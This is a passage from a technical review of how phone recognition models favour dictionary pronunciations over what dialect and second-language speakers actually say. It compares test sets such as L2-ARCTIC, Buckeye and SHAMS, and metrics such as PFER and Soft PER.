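Silence is also an imperfect stand-in for a dialect pronunciation. Someone who says [kol] in "cold last Sunday" moves straight from one l to the next, with no gap where the d would be. A short silence is part of how a d or t normally sounds, because the tongue briefly stops the air, so a model that writes a d in a silent gap after [kol] has reasonable evidence for it in the audio. The experiment shows that some models fill in missing sounds, but not that they override clear ones. Either memorised words or phonotactics could supply the missing phone, and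 the experiment does not separate the two.

### Memorised words

One of POWSM's tasks is to output phones from a recording and its written text, which allowed Li and colleagues to test how the text affects the output. They ran the model on Buckeye with the speech, the text or both, and compared the results with the phoneticians' transcriptions.

| Input | PFER |
|---|---|
| Speech only | 12.71% |
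| Speech and text | 16.38% |
| Text only | 23.44% |

Adding the text raised the error by 3.67 percentage points and made the output more standard. If the model had used the text only to resolve unclear sounds, the error should have fallen. In one example, the written transcript is "any holidays at all they just kind of ignore", but the phoneticians also heard the speaker say "so" before "they". The model transcribed the "so" when it had only the speech, but omitted it when it also had the text.

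This is good evidence that POWSM has learned to connect written words with standard pronunciations, and that these can override the sound. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary phone recognition, where the model has no text and must first recognise the words from the audio. POWSM's error on that task was 12.63%, almost the same as with speech only. The text-only result is also partly a malfunction. For "any holidays", the output began roughly like "eye hote dies", which is not a dictionary pronunciation.

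*HuPER* describes a test that needs no text. It compares how much probability a CTC model gives to the canonical and the realised pronunciation of the same recording. The test covers three features of casual American speech: the catch in the throat that replaces the t in "button", the quick tap that replaces the t in "water", and dropped consonants in clusters, as in "old man" without the d. For each feature, a speech synthesiser produced ten short phrases, and people listened to establish the realised pronunciation. The score is

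Δ = log P(canonical | x) / (length of canonical) − log P(realised | x) / (length of realised)

where length is the number of phones. A positive score means that the model favours the dictionary form. The paper compares the HuPER recogniser, which learned from human transcriptions and from corrected G2P labels, with a baseline built on XLSR, a model pretrained on speech in many languages.

| Feature | HuPER: dictionary form favoured | HuPER: median Δ | XLSR: dictionary form favoured | XLSR: median Δ |
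|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glottal stops ("a button") | 0 of 10 | −1.02 | 7 of 10 | +0.89 |
| Flaps ("water bottle") | 0 of 10 | −0.77 | 3 of 10 | −0.46 |
| Reduced clusters ("old man") | 2 of 10 | −0.42 | 9 of 10 | +0.41 |

The reduced clusters are the most relevant to "cold", and the baseline favoured the dictionary form in nine of the ten phrases. Its median score of +0.41 means that, per phone, it gave the dictionary form about 1.5 times the probability of the realised one. This category is also the easiest to interpret, because "old man" without the d uses only ordinary English phones. Glottal stops and flaps have their own symbols, and a model may give them low probabilities because they were rare in its labels.

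The score is slightly biased towards the dictionary form for reduced clusters, because that form is longer and the score divides log probability by length. The dictionary form of "old man" has six phones and the reduced form has five. If the model gave both a log probability of −5, Δ would still be −5/6 + 5/5 = +0.17. This bias could account for some of the baseline's positive scores, but HuPER's median was negative despite it. The sample is also small, at ten synthesised phrases per feature, and none of the phrases came from a dialect speaker.

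Phonotactics would not easily explain the baseline's preference. Without the d, "old man" has an l followed by an m, as in "helmet", and "last Sunday" without the t starts like "lass". These are normal English sequences, so the model has probably learned the words "old" and "last" instead. The distinction is one of degree, however, because a model that has learned long enough sequences of phones has in effect learned words. None of these experiments used invented words, which would separate the two explanations better. If a speaker read "nold" as [nol] and the model added a d, it could not have memorised the word.

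The clearest evidence that phonotactics plays a role comes from languages absent from the training data. It includes the transducers' results on DoReCo and Li and colleagues' finding that POWSM made more errors on unseen languages when they labelled the language as English than when they left it unspecified. For English dialects, memorised words are probably the more important cause, since CTC models and transducers scored about the same on English speech.

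*PEDBench* compares models on real speech from second-language speakers of English. It counts how often a model output the dictionary's phone where human annotators had marked a departure from it. The rate was 72% and 74% for the two ZIPA models, 57% and 44% for two Wav2Vec2Phoneme models, and 37% for HuPER. It was also 74% for PhoneticXEUS, the final model from *An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition*, which was trained on the same G2P labels as ZIPA but without consistency regularisation. A model can therefore have a strong bias toward dictionary pronunciations without consistency-regularised CTC.

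These percentages partly reflect how often a model departs from the dictionary, whether or not the speaker does. HuPER also replaced 20% of the phones that speakers had pronounced as in the dictionary, compared with 6% to 7% for ZIPA. When trained annotators retranscribed 100 of the recordings, they wrote the dictionary's phone in 49% of the places where the original annotators had marked a departure.

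## Test sets that compare the dictionary with what was said

Researchers can check whether a phone recogniser follows the speaker or the dictionary by scoring its output against both a transcription made by ear and the dictionary pronunciation of the sentence. Zhu and colleagues used this method to test their ZIPA models on about four hours of real speech. *HuPER* made a similar comparison with thirty synthesised phrases.

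### The same recordings with two transcripts

The recordings come from L2-ARCTIC, in which 24 second-language speakers of English read short sentences aloud. Their first languages are Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese. According to the documentation from Texas A&M University, annotators examined 3,599 of the 26,867 recordings, about 150 per speaker. They started from the dictionary phones, which software had aligned with the audio, and changed the labels where they heard something else. They marked 14,098 substituted phones, 3,420 missing ones and 1,092 added ones. That is about five differences from the dictionary per sentence, with sentences averaging about 32 phones.

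Zhu and colleagues made two test sets from these recordings. L2-Standard pairs each recording with the dictionary pronunciation of its sentence, and L2-Perceived pairs it with what the annotators heard. Because both sets use the same audio, a difference between a model's two scores cannot come from the speakers, the microphones or the difficulty of the sentences.

Suppose one of the speakers read "cold" as [kol]. For each of several possible outputs, the table gives the feature-based distance to each transcript and the difference between the two.

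| Model's output | Distance to dictionary form [kold] | Distance to realised form [kol] | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| [kold] | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| [kol] | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| [gol] | 1.04 | 0.04 | −1 |
| nothing | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Let D be the average distance between the two transcripts of a recording. A model that copies the dictionary perfectly scores 0 on L2-Standard and D on L2-Perceived, so its gap is +D. A model that transcribes every sound faithfully scores D on L2-Standard and 0 on L2-Perceived, so its gap is −D. Mistakes unrelated to the dictionary, such as g for k, raise both scores and don't change the gap. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the scores. In the last row, for example, a model that outputs nothing has the same gap as a perfect transcription.

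The annotation counts give a rough value for D, the upper limit on any model's gap. Each missing or added phone counts as 1, and together they contribute 1.25 per sentence. There are also 3.9 substitutions per sentence, which add another 0.8 if each changes five of the 24 features on average. D would then be about 2, or somewhat more if the two transcripts also differ in notation.

### How the ZIPA models scored

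Zhu and colleagues trained the ZIPA models from scratch on the G2P labels of IPAPack++, in two sizes of about 64 million and 300 million parameters. On nine test sets with the same kind of label, the best ZIPA model had an average distance of 2.70 per recording, far below the 11.88 of the best earlier model. Even the small ZIPA models did better than earlier models with 300 million parameters.

The lead shrinks as the labels differ more from dictionary pronunciations. The next table compares lv-60, a version of Wav2Vec2Phoneme, with the most extensively trained large ZIPA model, whose training data included recordings labelled by other ZIPA models.

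| Test set | Source of the labels | Wav2Vec2Phoneme | ZIPA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean recordings | G2P | 4.09 | 0.66 | −84% |
| L2-Standard | Dictionary | 2.89 | 1.75 | −39% |
| L2-Perceived | Annotators | 3.95 | 3.67 | −7% |
| Buckeye | Phoneticians | 3.85 | 3.92 | +2% |

LibriSpeech and Buckeye differ in speakers and style of speech, but L2-Standard and L2-Perceived use the same recordings. On those recordings, the distance to the dictionary pronunciations fell by 1.14, while the distance to what the annotators heard fell by only 0.28.

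Part of ZIPA's improvement may come from better recognition of sounds. About five phones in six are the same in both transcripts, and recognising those better would lower both scores equally. Any difference between the changes in the two scores must therefore come from phones where the transcripts disagree. If ZIPA's outputs there changed from the realised phone to the dictionary's, each change would lower the score against the dictionary transcript and raise the score against the realised one by the same amount. On that assumption, better recognition accounts for 0.71 of the improvement on L2-Standard, and movement towards the dictionary accounts for 0.43.

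Differences in notation could explain some of this. If the dictionary transcripts share symbol conventions with ZIPA's training labels but the annotators' transcripts do not, learning those conventions also widens the gap.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one second-language speaker's recording of "Will we ever forget it". They compare ZIPA's output with the dictionary pronunciation and the perceived transcription, which differ after the v of "ever" and elsewhere. The output is closer to the dictionary pronunciation. They conclude that the models match frequent patterns of phones instead of transcribing what the speaker produced, and attribute this to the dictionary-style training labels. One example does not show how common such errors are, but the scores over all 3,599 recordings show the same pattern.

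### Longer training and the gap

Zhu and colleagues tested four models after 300,000 and after 500,000 training steps. The gap grew in all four.

| Model | L2-Standard | L2-Perceived | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transducer | 2.26 → 1.99 | 3.85 → 3.80 | 1.59 → 1.81 |
| Large transducer | 1.79 → 1.68 | 3.67 → 3.63 | 1.88 → 1.95 |
| Small CTC model | 3.42 → 2.54 | 5.13 → 4.60 | 1.71 → 2.06 |
| Large CTC model | 2.15 → 1.87 | 3.71 → 3.69 | 1.56 → 1.82 |

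For the large CTC model, the extra steps lowered the L2-Standard score by 13% and the L2-Perceived score by less than 1%. This is consistent with models memorising words late in training. The longer training made all four models slightly better at transcribing what the speakers said and much better at reproducing the dictionary.

The later training with extra recordings widened the large CTC model's gap to 1.92 but narrowed the small one's from 2.06 to 1.85, mostly because the small model improved on L2-Perceived, where it had been doing badly.

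A model can have a small gap because it is inaccurate on both transcripts. MultIPA, an earlier recogniser from Taguchi and colleagues, had the smallest gap in the comparison, at 0.02, with scores of 5.86 on L2-Standard and 5.88 on L2-Perceived. A model that accurately transcribed the speakers' pronunciation would have a low score on L2-Perceived and a gap of around −2. MultIPA's output was 60% further from what the speakers said than the best ZIPA model's output. Its developers fine-tuned it on seven languages that did not include English, so it had little opportunity to memorise English words, and it made so many other errors that its output was about equally far from both transcripts.

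A model that returned empty transcripts would seem to do even better, with a gap of about −0.65 phones per sentence. Speakers in L2-ARCTIC omitted more phones than they added, so the perceived transcripts are shorter than the dictionary ones by that amount.

### Conversations in Buckeye

L2-ARCTIC consists of read sentences, and people pronounce words more fully when reading than in conversation. *The Buckeye corpus of conversational speech* (Pitt, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes a collection of 307,000 words of conversation from 40 speakers in central Ohio. The speakers answered a newspaper advertisement for a focus group on local issues, and each gave an interview of about an hour. According to Ohio State University's *Buckeye Corpus* page, the researchers told them the real purpose only afterwards, so they had no reason to watch their pronunciation.

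Zhu and colleagues cut the interviews at silences of at least 200 milliseconds and kept stretches of 20 to 50 phonemes, about eight hours in total. Similar lengths matter because their version of PFER tends to be higher for longer recordings.

On Buckeye, the ZIPA models that use the full set of symbols scored between 3.87 and 4.71, all worse than the 3.85 of the lv-60 version of Wav2Vec2Phoneme. Longer training changed the large models' scores by 0.02 at most and made the small CTC model slightly worse. The fourfold improvement on dictionary-style tests therefore did not extend to casual speech.

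This result is harder to interpret than the one from L2-ARCTIC, because Zhu and colleagues did not also score Buckeye against dictionary pronunciations. ZIPA could have become both better at recognising sounds and more likely to write standard forms, with the two effects cancelling out, or it could have changed very little on this kind of speech. A second set of transcripts, generated from a dictionary, would help decide between these explanations. Making it would take almost no work, because Buckeye already includes the written words.

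### A control without audio

Most phones in human transcriptions match the dictionary, so a low error against those transcriptions is hard to judge without a baseline. Grapheme-to-phoneme (G2P) software can serve as the baseline because it predicts pronunciations from spelling, without using the audio. Its error measures how far the dictionary pronunciations are from the human transcriptions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran this control on the Speech Accent Archive, one of PRiSM's test sets, in which second-language speakers with 391 different first languages read a paragraph beginning "Please call Stella". CharsiuG2P, one of the tools used to make the IPAPack++ labels, had a PFER of 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for the best ZIPA model and 13.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose 2025 model that accepts audio.

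Everyone in the archive reads the same paragraph, so the control in effect gives the same transcript for all 3,019 recordings. That transcript was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1.3 percentage points less accurate than ZIPA.

The control has a large advantage because it receives the correct text, while a speech model has to infer everything from the audio, including sounds that the speaker pronounced in the standard way. Gemini's higher error therefore does not prove that it wrote dictionary pronunciations, since it may have misrecognized words or used unusual symbols. A model that copied the dictionary perfectly would have scored about 10%, like the control.

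*Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription* offers a broader comparison. The differences between eSpeak's output and the expert transcriptions, used earlier to measure label error, can also serve as a control for speech models. The third column below gives the lowest error among seven earlier recognisers. The last column gives the error of the paper's own model, trained on about 41 hours of human transcriptions.

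| Test set | eSpeak, given the text | Best earlier recogniser | Model trained on human transcriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Ocean | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| ISLE | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| EpaDB | 3.9% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| TIMIT | 5.0% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| PSST | 25.8% | 13.5% | 5.3% |

eSpeak came closer to the experts' transcriptions than all seven earlier recognisers on four of the five sets, without processing any audio. The exception was PSST, the recordings of people with aphasia. The new model did better than eSpeak on three sets, but not on Speech Ocean or on ISLE, the only set from which it had no training recordings.

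These figures depend as much on the test sets as on the recognisers. On Speech Ocean, the dictionary and the human transcription differ by only 2.3%, so most of a recogniser's 9.0% error is unrelated to whether it followed the dictionary or the speaker. Two models could have the same score there and treat non-standard pronunciations quite differently. ISLE's references probably stay close to the dictionary because, according to ISLRN's *ISLE Speech Corpus* (2014) entry, a recogniser produced the phone labels first and linguists then marked the errors.

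The same reasoning applies to L2-Perceived. If D is about 2, a program that printed each sentence's dictionary pronunciation would score about 2, while the best ZIPA model scored 3.63. A model could therefore improve its L2-Perceived score by getting better at copying the dictionary, so researchers need both scores to interpret either one.

### What PRiSM adds

PRiSM includes six tests of transcription accuracy. Three use English: TIMIT, the perceived transcriptions of L2-ARCTIC, and the Speech Accent Archive. The other three use languages for which the dedicated phone recognisers had no labelled training data: 45 from DoReCo, 95 from VoxAngeles, and Tusom. On the English sets, both ZIPA models averaged a PFER of 10.6%. PhoneticXEUS, which Bharadwaj and colleagues introduced two months later, also scored 10.6% on accented English.

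Scores on PRiSM are not always comparable between papers. PRiSM uses all 6,300 TIMIT recordings, including the 4,620 in the standard training set. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) trains its models on those 4,620 recordings, so it excludes them from testing.

The benchmark also has nine tests of whether a recogniser's output is useful for other tasks. These include rating how intelligible people with dysarthria (a motor speech disorder) are, detecting speech disorders in children, and identifying languages. Two of the nine give indirect evidence about standard-pronunciation bias, because they depend on how a speaker's pronunciation differs from other people's.

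In the first test, a small neural network predicts the speaker's first language from the phone transcripts alone. If a recogniser writes the dictionary form for everyone, its transcripts contain little information about the speaker's first language. The recordings come from L2-ARCTIC and from native speakers reading the same kind of sentence. A second version of the test uses the internal activity in the recogniser's last layer instead of the transcripts. Scores are F1, a measure of classification accuracy, and simple guessing scores 14.3.

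| Recogniser | From the transcripts | From internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| MultIPA | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| Wav2Vec2Phoneme, XLSR-53 version | 43.1 | 47.0 |
| Wav2Vec2Phoneme, lv-60 version | 38.0 | 60.7 |
| ZIPA, CTC | 30.5 | 73.4 |
| POWSM-CTC | 29.8 | 53.0 |
| POWSM | 28.0 | 68.0 |

The three recognisers at the bottom of the table were trained on IPAPack++, and their transcripts contain the least information about the speaker's accent. Yet ZIPA's internal activity contains the most of any model listed. This suggests that ZIPA picks up how the speaker pronounced the sentence but loses much of that information when it outputs phones. The two columns are not strictly comparable, since internal activity can also carry information about the voice and the recording that a transcript leaves out. ZIPA also has fewer symbols, so its transcripts can record fewer fine distinctions.

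MultIPA ranks first on transcripts, although its PFER on L2-ARCTIC, 15.5%, is the highest of all the models in PRiSM. A neural network can use consistent errors. If a recogniser always writes one wrong vowel for Korean speakers and another for Hindi speakers, its transcripts separate the two groups well, but they would still mislead a teacher or clinician.

The second test uses recordings from Vaani, a collection of speech from across India, to locate speakers within the Hindi-speaking region, which is about 1,500 km from east to west and 1,700 km from north to south. The network missed the true location by an average of 146 km when it used transcripts from dedicated phone recognisers, and by 253 km when it used internal activity. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example from Bangru, a dialect of Haryanvi whose speakers tend to double consonants. When a speaker pronounced the loanword "cooler"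 as [kullar], the lv-60 version of Wav2Vec2Phoneme transcribed the double l, and the network used it as evidence of the location.

Phone recognisers trained on G2P labels preserve some dialect features. The test does not show how many, because the transcripts also capture word endings and vocabulary, which vary by region too. General-purpose models did much worse when asked for the location directly. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni answered New Delhi for nearly every recording, and about 65% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers fell into three or four clusters near New Delhi.

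### Native dialects and second-language speech

Most of the English test sets contain second-language speech. Li and colleagues tested POWSM on five varieties of English, adding DoReCo South-England, EpaDB and Speech Ocean to the two sets from Zhu and colleagues. Of these additions, only DoReCo South-England contains native speech, with about 46 minutes from two speakers. The table lists the main sets with human phonetic transcriptions.

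| Test set | Speakers | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|
| **Native varieties** | | |
| TIMIT | 630 Americans from eight dialect regions | Read sentences |
| Buckeye | 40 residents of Columbus, Ohio | Interviews |
| DoReCo South-England | 2 speakers of southern British English | Language documentation |
| SHAMS | Speakers of five Levantine Arabic varieties | Television dialogue, interviews and conversation |
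| **Second-language English** | | |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 people with six first languages | Read sentences |
| Speech Accent Archive | People with 391 first languages | One read paragraph |
| EpaDB | 50 Argentinian Spanish speakers | Short recordings |
| Speech Ocean | 250 Mandarin speakers | Short recordings |

Speech Ocean is unusual among the second-language sets because half of its speakers are children. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had five experts annotate each of its 5,000 recordings so that developers could test software for assessing pronunciation (*speechocean762*).

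The English sets cover region better than social group. TIMIT is the only one with speakers from many American regions, and they read prepared sentences. Buckeye has casual speech from 40 speakers balanced by age and gender, but all were white, longtime Columbus residents. None of the sets targets African American English or another English sociolect. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that PRiSM's coverage of dialects, accents and speaking styles is incomplete.

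Results on second-language speech are not a reliable substitute for results on native speech. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the ZIPA model with the most training had a lower PFER than Wav2Vec2Phoneme on both native sets, 12.1% against 12.5% on Buckeye and 17.1% against 18.6% on DoReCo South-England. Its PFER was much higher on the second-language sets, 14.6% against 9.9% on EpaDB and 18.2% against 13.6% on Speech Ocean. Someone who used the second-language results to choose a recogniser for American conversations would have picked Wav2Vec2Phoneme, which did slightly worse on Buckeye.

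Whether a departure from the dictionary counts as an error also depends on the speaker. The L2-ARCTIC guidelines define the "correct" phone as the one the speaker should have produced, and annotators marked everything else as an error. That is reasonable for a learner who wants to sound like a speaker of standard American English, but [kol] is a correct pronunciation of "cold" for a speaker of African American English. A recogniser might transcribe a learner's unusual vowel accurately and still add a d wherever a dialect speaker drops one.

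### Levantine Arabic

The most detailed test of native dialects is in Arabic. *An Audio-Grounded Pronunciation Benchmark for Levantine Arabic* (Sapirstein, Mattar and colleagues, 2026) introduced SHAMS, a test set of 1,300 utterances with just over two hours of speech. It covers urban and rural Palestinian, and urban Jordanian, Lebanese and Syrian Arabic, with about 3,100 words of each.

Each utterance has four tiers: the audio, ordinary Arabic spelling, spelling with marks for short vowels and doubled consonants, and a phonetic transcription. The phonetic transcription is needed because Arabic spelling, even with all the marks, leaves out much of the variation in pronunciation. For example, city speakers pronounce the letter qaf in the word for "I can" as a glottal stop, rural speakers as k and Bedouin speakers as g, but the word is spelled the same way for all three.

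The four tiers let researchers run the text-only control and a speech model on the same utterances. Sapirstein and colleagues measured character error rate, which works like PER but counts written characters. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an error rate of 20.5% when it transcribed the sounds directly from the audio. The rate fell to 18.9% when the model first wrote the words and then converted them to sounds without the audio, and to 13.0% when it was given the correct text and no audio. Knowing the words therefore helped more than hearing the pronunciation, as in most of the English sets. Part of the difference came from formatting, because the speech models sometimes replied in Arabic script, which counted as entirely wrong.

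The result depends on which pronunciation the text-only system supplies. Sapirstein and colleagues gave Gemini instructions and examples for Levantine pronunciation. CharsiuG2P, which had no such guidance, made errors at a rate of 34.8% and mostly produced forms from Modern Standard Arabic, the variety taught in school and used in writing and news. A recogniser trained on CharsiuG2P's output would learn pronunciations that hardly anyone uses in everyday conversation.

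None of the text-only systems produced the rural k for qaf. They wrote the standard q or the urban catch in the throat instead. Their overall scores do not reveal this. When converting text to sounds, Gemini had an error rate of 11.8% on rural Palestinian and 12.1% on urban Palestinian, so it appeared to handle the rural variety slightly better even though it missed one of that variety's best-known features. Evaluators have to count how often a system gets that sound right to detect such an error.

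SHAMS contains no Bedouin speech, and its only rural variety is Palestinian. All the rural recordings come from scripted television dialogue, and Sapirstein and colleagues warn that some of the actors may not be native speakers of the variety they portray.

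## Biased references and unstable metrics

Annotators listened to the recordings in L2-ARCTIC and Buckeye, but collections that note speakers' ethnicity, age or region usually have only ordinary written transcripts. Researchers who want to compare social groups often generate the reference transcripts with G2P software, as developers do for training labels, so the test has the same bias as the models it is meant to evaluate.

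### Error rates by social group

*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026) compares the error rates of two phone recognisers across accent, ethnicity, age and gender. The recognisers were the large ZIPA model with the most training and WhisperIPA, a small version of Whisper with 74 million parameters, fine-tuned on 15,000 samples derived from Common Voice.

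Saha and colleagues used three English collections. The Sonos Voice Control dataset contains read speech for testing voice assistants, EdAcc contains Zoom conversations between people with many accents, and CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, consists of interviews. They also used spontaneous speech in Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, from the WAXAL collection. They converted the written transcripts to reference phones with G2P+, a tool by Goriely and Buttery. They then removed stress and length marks from both the references and the models' output, and merged the various symbols for r.

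The table gives differences in average PER between groups, in percentage points. Soft PER ignores some substitutions. "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Groups compared | ZIPA, PER | ZIPA, Soft PER | WhisperIPA, PER | WhisperIPA, Soft PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino vs Southern US (Sonos) | +6.2 | +3.9 | +6.9 | +3.6 |
| Asian vs Southern US (Sonos) | +2.9 | +1.8 | +4.9 | +2.9 |
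| Black vs white (EdAcc) | +7.4 | +5.4 | +8.5 n.s. | +6.7 n.s. |
| Black vs South Asian (EdAcc) | +8.2 | +6.2 n.s. | +15.7 | +14.4 |
| Under 20 vs 20–29 (CORAAL) | +9.2 | +7.0 | +15.9 | +15.2 |
| Women vs men (Sonos) | +0.1 n.s. | +0.1 n.s. | −0.1 n.s. | 0.0 n.s. |

In the Sonos collection, "Latino" and "Asian" refer to second-language speakers from Latin America and Asia living in the United States. Latino speakers had the highest error rates. For ZIPA, their PER was 5.7 points above the overall average, and their Soft PER was 3.7 points above. The six groups of native speakers from different American regions had similar error rates.

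The ethnicity results are less certain, because the EdAcc groups had only 6 to 23 speakers each. Gender made little difference, except that ZIPA's PER in Shona was 6.7 points higher for women.

### How Soft PER works

Saha and colleagues designed Soft PER because a different pronunciation of a phoneme is not necessarily a recognition error. It uses the same edit distance as PER, but some substitutions cost nothing:

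c = 0 if the two phones are identical, belong to the same class or form a listed pair for that language; otherwise c = 1

The classes apply to every language. Saha and colleagues used AlloVera, a database of how 14 languages pronounce their phonemes, to group variants such as p with and without a puff of air. They also merged phonemes that differ in only one of 34 features. This gave 62 classes covering 254 phones. The 90 pairs apply only to particular languages and come from phones that belong to different phonemes in different languages, such as the quick tap that is a t in English "water" but an r in Spanish "pero".

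Soft PER doesn't penalize swaps within certain pairs of sounds. The English pairs include k with g and t with d, so a model that writes "gold" when the speaker said "cold" gets a perfect score. The pairs also match the th of "bath" with s, but not with the f common in African American English. Missing sounds still count as full errors, so Soft PER penalizes consonant cluster reduction as much as ordinary PER does.

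Saha and colleagues reason that if the group differences came mainly from similar-sounding substitutions, Soft PER should have narrowed them substantially. Because the pattern stayed much the same, they suggest that recognition errors also play a part. But the Latino speakers' difference from the average shrank by about a third. Soft PER also covers no deletions and only some accent features, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this incomplete coverage may explain its limited effect.

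Soft PER can also create differences. Saha and colleagues tested two models on 11 languages. Averaged over both models, PER was 36% higher in the eight languages they classed as low-resource than in English, Spanish and French, while Soft PER was about twice as high in the low-resource group. ZIPA's Spanish error fell from 33.3% under PER to 10.4% under Soft PER, but its scores for Arabic, Bangla, Hindi, Panjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Shona did not change. These are the only seven languages without pairs in the list. The wider gap therefore reflects which languages AlloVera covers, not how well the models recognise them.

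### Why a faithful transcription scores worse

A more lenient score cannot correct a wrong reference. For example, if a speaker pronounces "cold last" as [kol læs] and G2P software gives the reference [kold læst], the reference has eight phones, two of which the speaker did not pronounce.

| Model's output | PER | Soft PER |
|---|---|---|
| [kol læs], as the speaker said it | 25% | 25% |
| [kold læst], as in the dictionary | 0% | 0% |

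The model that transcribes the speaker correctly gets two errors, and the one that adds two sounds gets none. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that G2P references can cause pronunciation differences to be counted as recognition errors, which raises the measured error for accented and dialect speech.

The size and even the direction of the distortion depend on the model. Let d be the share of phones in which a group departs from the dictionary, s the share of those departures where the model writes the dictionary's phone anyway, and e the rate of all other errors. If the model always writes either the dictionary's phone or the speaker's at a departure, then

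PER against the dictionary ≈ e + d · (1 − s)

PER against what speakers said ≈ e + d · s

Second-language speakers in L2-ARCTIC departed from the dictionary in about 16% of phones. Assume that native speakers do so in 4%, and that e is the same for both groups. The difference between the groups is then:

| Model | Measured against the dictionary | Measured against what speakers said |
|---|---|---|
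| Always follows the speaker (s = 0) | 12 points | 0 points |
| Always follows the dictionary (s = 1) | 0 points | 12 points |
| Follows the dictionary at 73% of departures | 3.2 points | 8.8 points |

This test shows no gap between the groups for the model with the strongest bias toward standard pronunciation, but it does show one for the unbiased model. The 73% in the last row is the average for the two ZIPA models in PEDBench. At that rate, dictionary references hide more of the difference between groups than they create, so ZIPA's disadvantage for Latino speakers may be larger than Saha and colleagues measured. The earlier L2-ARCTIC results also suggest this, since ZIPA's output was about twice as far from the annotators' transcriptions as from the dictionary pronunciations.

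The lack of transcriptions made by ear also limits what the study can show about African American English. Speakers under 20 in CORAAL had higher error rates than older speakers. The younger speakers may use more dialect features, or the models may recognise children's voices less well. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Native speakers of Irish

Irish has three major dialects, Ulster, Connacht and Munster, and no single pronunciation that all native speakers share. Lane (2026), in *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)*, trained a phone recogniser to judge a speech synthesiser's output. The recogniser's training labels came from an 11,532-word lexicon taken from Wiktionary.

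Before relying on the recogniser, Lane tested it on recordings of real people and compared its output with one canonical pronunciation of each text. The PER was 61% for native speakers from the Gaeltacht, the Irish-speaking regions, and 23% for speakers of unknown background, although learners made many of the recordings in the collection.

On a score meant to measure good pronunciation, native speakers had thus done far worse than a group that probably included many learners. Lane concluded that the score measured conformity to a standard-leaning form, and rejected it as a test of how native someone sounds. The lexicon gives different pronunciations in different dialects for 4,354 of its words, and these words make up a third of running text. But dialect may not explain the whole difference, because the recogniser was trained mostly on crowdsourced recordings and so may also make more genuine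 errors on fluent native speech.

Lane's remedy is to compare each speaker with the canonical forms of their own dialect. This requires knowing the dialect, but only 21% of the Irish recordings in Common Voice have an accent label. It also requires a pronunciation for every word. Lane trained a small dialect-aware G2P model, but its PER on unseen words was 51%, which Lane attributes to inconsistent transcriptions in Wiktionary. Even a good dialect dictionary would give one form per word, but speakers of African American English sometimes pronounce the d in "cold" and sometimes drop it.

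### Errors in human transcriptions

Transcription by ear avoids the dictionary's errors but introduces others. Transcribers often disagree on narrow transcriptions, partly because they have to represent continuous variation in speech with discrete symbols. For example, the delay between releasing a p or b and vibrating the vocal folds can be any length, and languages divide that range differently. Zhu and colleagues add that transcribers' linguistic background and theoretical views affect what they write, and that an objectively true transcription may not exist, so they chose the more lenient PFER.

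Lenient scoring helps with random disagreement, but transcribers can also err systematically. *Accent-induced coder bias* tested this by comparing professional, linguistically trained coders' transcriptions of the vowel in the German word "Bären" (bears) with acoustic measurements of the same vowels. The coders relied only partly on the acoustics. The rest of the variation in their transcriptions correlated with how strong the speaker's accent was overall. They had transcribed what they expected to hear in the local dialect, which was quite different from what the speakers produced. A sociolinguistic analysis based on the transcriptions also gave considerably different results from one based on the measurements.

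This evidence comes from one vowel in one language, but dialect test sets could have the same problem. If a transcriber expects [kol] from a speaker and writes it even when the speaker pronounced the d, a recogniser that correctly outputs [kold] is marked wrong. The L2-ARCTIC procedure could have the opposite effect, because its annotators corrected dictionary labels, and wherever they overlooked a departure from the dictionary pronunciation, the dictionary label stayed in place.

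After having a trained phonologist inspect the L2-ARCTIC transcriptions, Li and colleagues reported that they were "of extremely poor quality". They still used the collection to test POWSM, though for better transcription quality they took versions of their English test sets that others had preprocessed. L2-ARCTIC made up a fifth of their average score on varieties of English. On that average, the ZIPA model with the most training was slightly ahead of POWSM, at 14.3% against 14.4%. Without L2-ARCTIC, POWSM would be ahead, at 15.2% against 15.5%. Wav2Vec2Phoneme has the lowest average either way.

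Poor labels also affect estimates of standard-pronunciation bias. If PEDBench's second group of annotators was right, speakers had used the dictionary's phone at 49% of the marked departures, and a model that wrote it there was correct. ZIPA writes the dictionary's phone about 93% of the time when the speaker used it. Its 73% rate at marked departures would then consist of:

0.73 ≈ 0.49 · 0.93 + 0.51 · s

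This gives s ≈ 0.54 for the real departures, so the bias affects about half of them instead of three quarters. In the earlier example with two groups, the last row would change from 3.2 and 8.8 points to about 5.5 and 6.5, and the two kinds of reference would give similar results. The re-annotation covered few recordings, and the second group of annotators may have been too inclined to write the standard form. Still, the conclusion that dictionary references understate ZIPA's disadvantage depends heavily on whose transcriptions are right.

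### Incompatible versions of PFER

Papers use the name PFER for at least two different quantities. Zhu and colleagues report an average cost per recording, which grows with length, while Li and colleagues divide the total cost by the number of phones in the references. The choice can reverse a comparison, as it does for the large ZIPA model trained with CTC:

| Test set | Typical recording | Average cost per recording | Cost per phone |
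|---|---|---|---|
| VoxAngeles | One word | 0.77 | 17.0% |
| Buckeye | 20 to 50 phones | 3.93 | 12.0% |

By the first measure, the model appears to do five times better on isolated words from unseen languages than on American conversations, but by the second it does worse on the isolated words. The two papers' results on Buckeye are consistent, because dividing 3.93 by 12.0% gives about 33 phones per recording, which is within the range that Zhu and colleagues selected.

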